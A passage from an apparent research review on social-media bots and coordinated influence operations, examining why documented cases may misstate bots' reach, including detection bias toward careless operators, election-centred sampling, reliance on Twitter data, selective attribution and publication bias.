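The British accounts may have been a weaker group. The researchers identified them by their similar behaviour, so they could have been party supporters with no central organiser. The makeup of the state-backed networks also favours the campaigns. Each network contained the campaign's accounts and a comparison group that had used the same hashtags, and the campaign's accounts made up 37% of the United Arab Emirates network. An account can be central in such a network but obscure on Twitter as a whole. The simulation estimates how far a message could travel among these users, which is useful for comparing campaigns but cannot replace a count of views.

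### Which operations come to light

Careless operators are overrepresented in the documented cases. Investigators found fox8 because its bots posted ChatGPT's refusals, and the Russian bots of 2011 because their email addresses followed a pattern. Ichikawa and colleagues found their network by stripping emoji, links, spaces and other small variations from posts, then looking for wording that several accounts had repeated. Without the first step, they would have matched only 2,327 of the 65.6 million posts that carried the most common wording. The method still misses accounts that reword their posts, so the finding that these networks are crude applies only to those that repeat themselves.

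The documented cases may understate what bots can do, because careful operators may reach more people than the clumsy ones that researchers find. The cases could also overstate it, because a botnet that nobody encounters goes unreported, while a fake that fools journalists, like the Evin prison video, is very likely to be investigated. The typical account in the network studied by Ichikawa and colleagues was active for less than two days, and X eventually suspended 97% of the accounts. Low reach in such a case may reflect the platform's defences as much as the operator's lack of skill.

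The documented cases also depend on where researchers look. Yang and colleagues found that elections were the most popular subject among 911 publications on social bots. A study that collects tweets by election hashtag can find only bots that mention the election. Ichikawa and colleagues instead began with all posts that X had classified as Japanese, and only 0.038% of the coordinated accounts' posts made political claims. A language model sorted the posts, and human checks barely changed the political share. The figure covers only one language group on one platform, so it cannot represent all bots, but it suggests that collecting data around elections makes bots look far more political than they are.

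According to *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024), coordinated accounts usually make up a very small share of the accounts and messages on a topic, but most earlier detection work assumed a much larger share. Tests based on that assumption understate the problem of false positives in an ordinary debate, which also affects estimates of how common coordinated accounts are.

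Most of the evidence comes from Twitter. Ng and Carley compared bots on Twitter and Telegram during the pandemic and found that their language differed from people's in similar ways on both platforms, but they did not compare reach. The low exposure to bots that researchers found on Twitter may not carry over to TikTok, where a video can spread even if the account that posted it has no followers.

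The list of known operators depends partly on who exposes the operations. American prosecutors described the Russian bot farm, and an American company disclosed the Chinese accounts on X. Journalists revealed the American military's own campaign in the Philippines. Governments have far more reason to publicise their rivals' operations than their own, so a table of attributed cases cannot show which countries use bots most.

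Finally, journals in many fields prefer positive results, and bot research is unlikely to be an exception. A paper reporting that a minor election attracted no detectable bots would be hard to publish and would get no news coverage. The null results that did become well known concern the Internet Research Agency, which was already so notorious that finding no effect was news. If null results on obscure debates have gone unpublished, the published studies exaggerate both how often bots appear and how often they have an effect.
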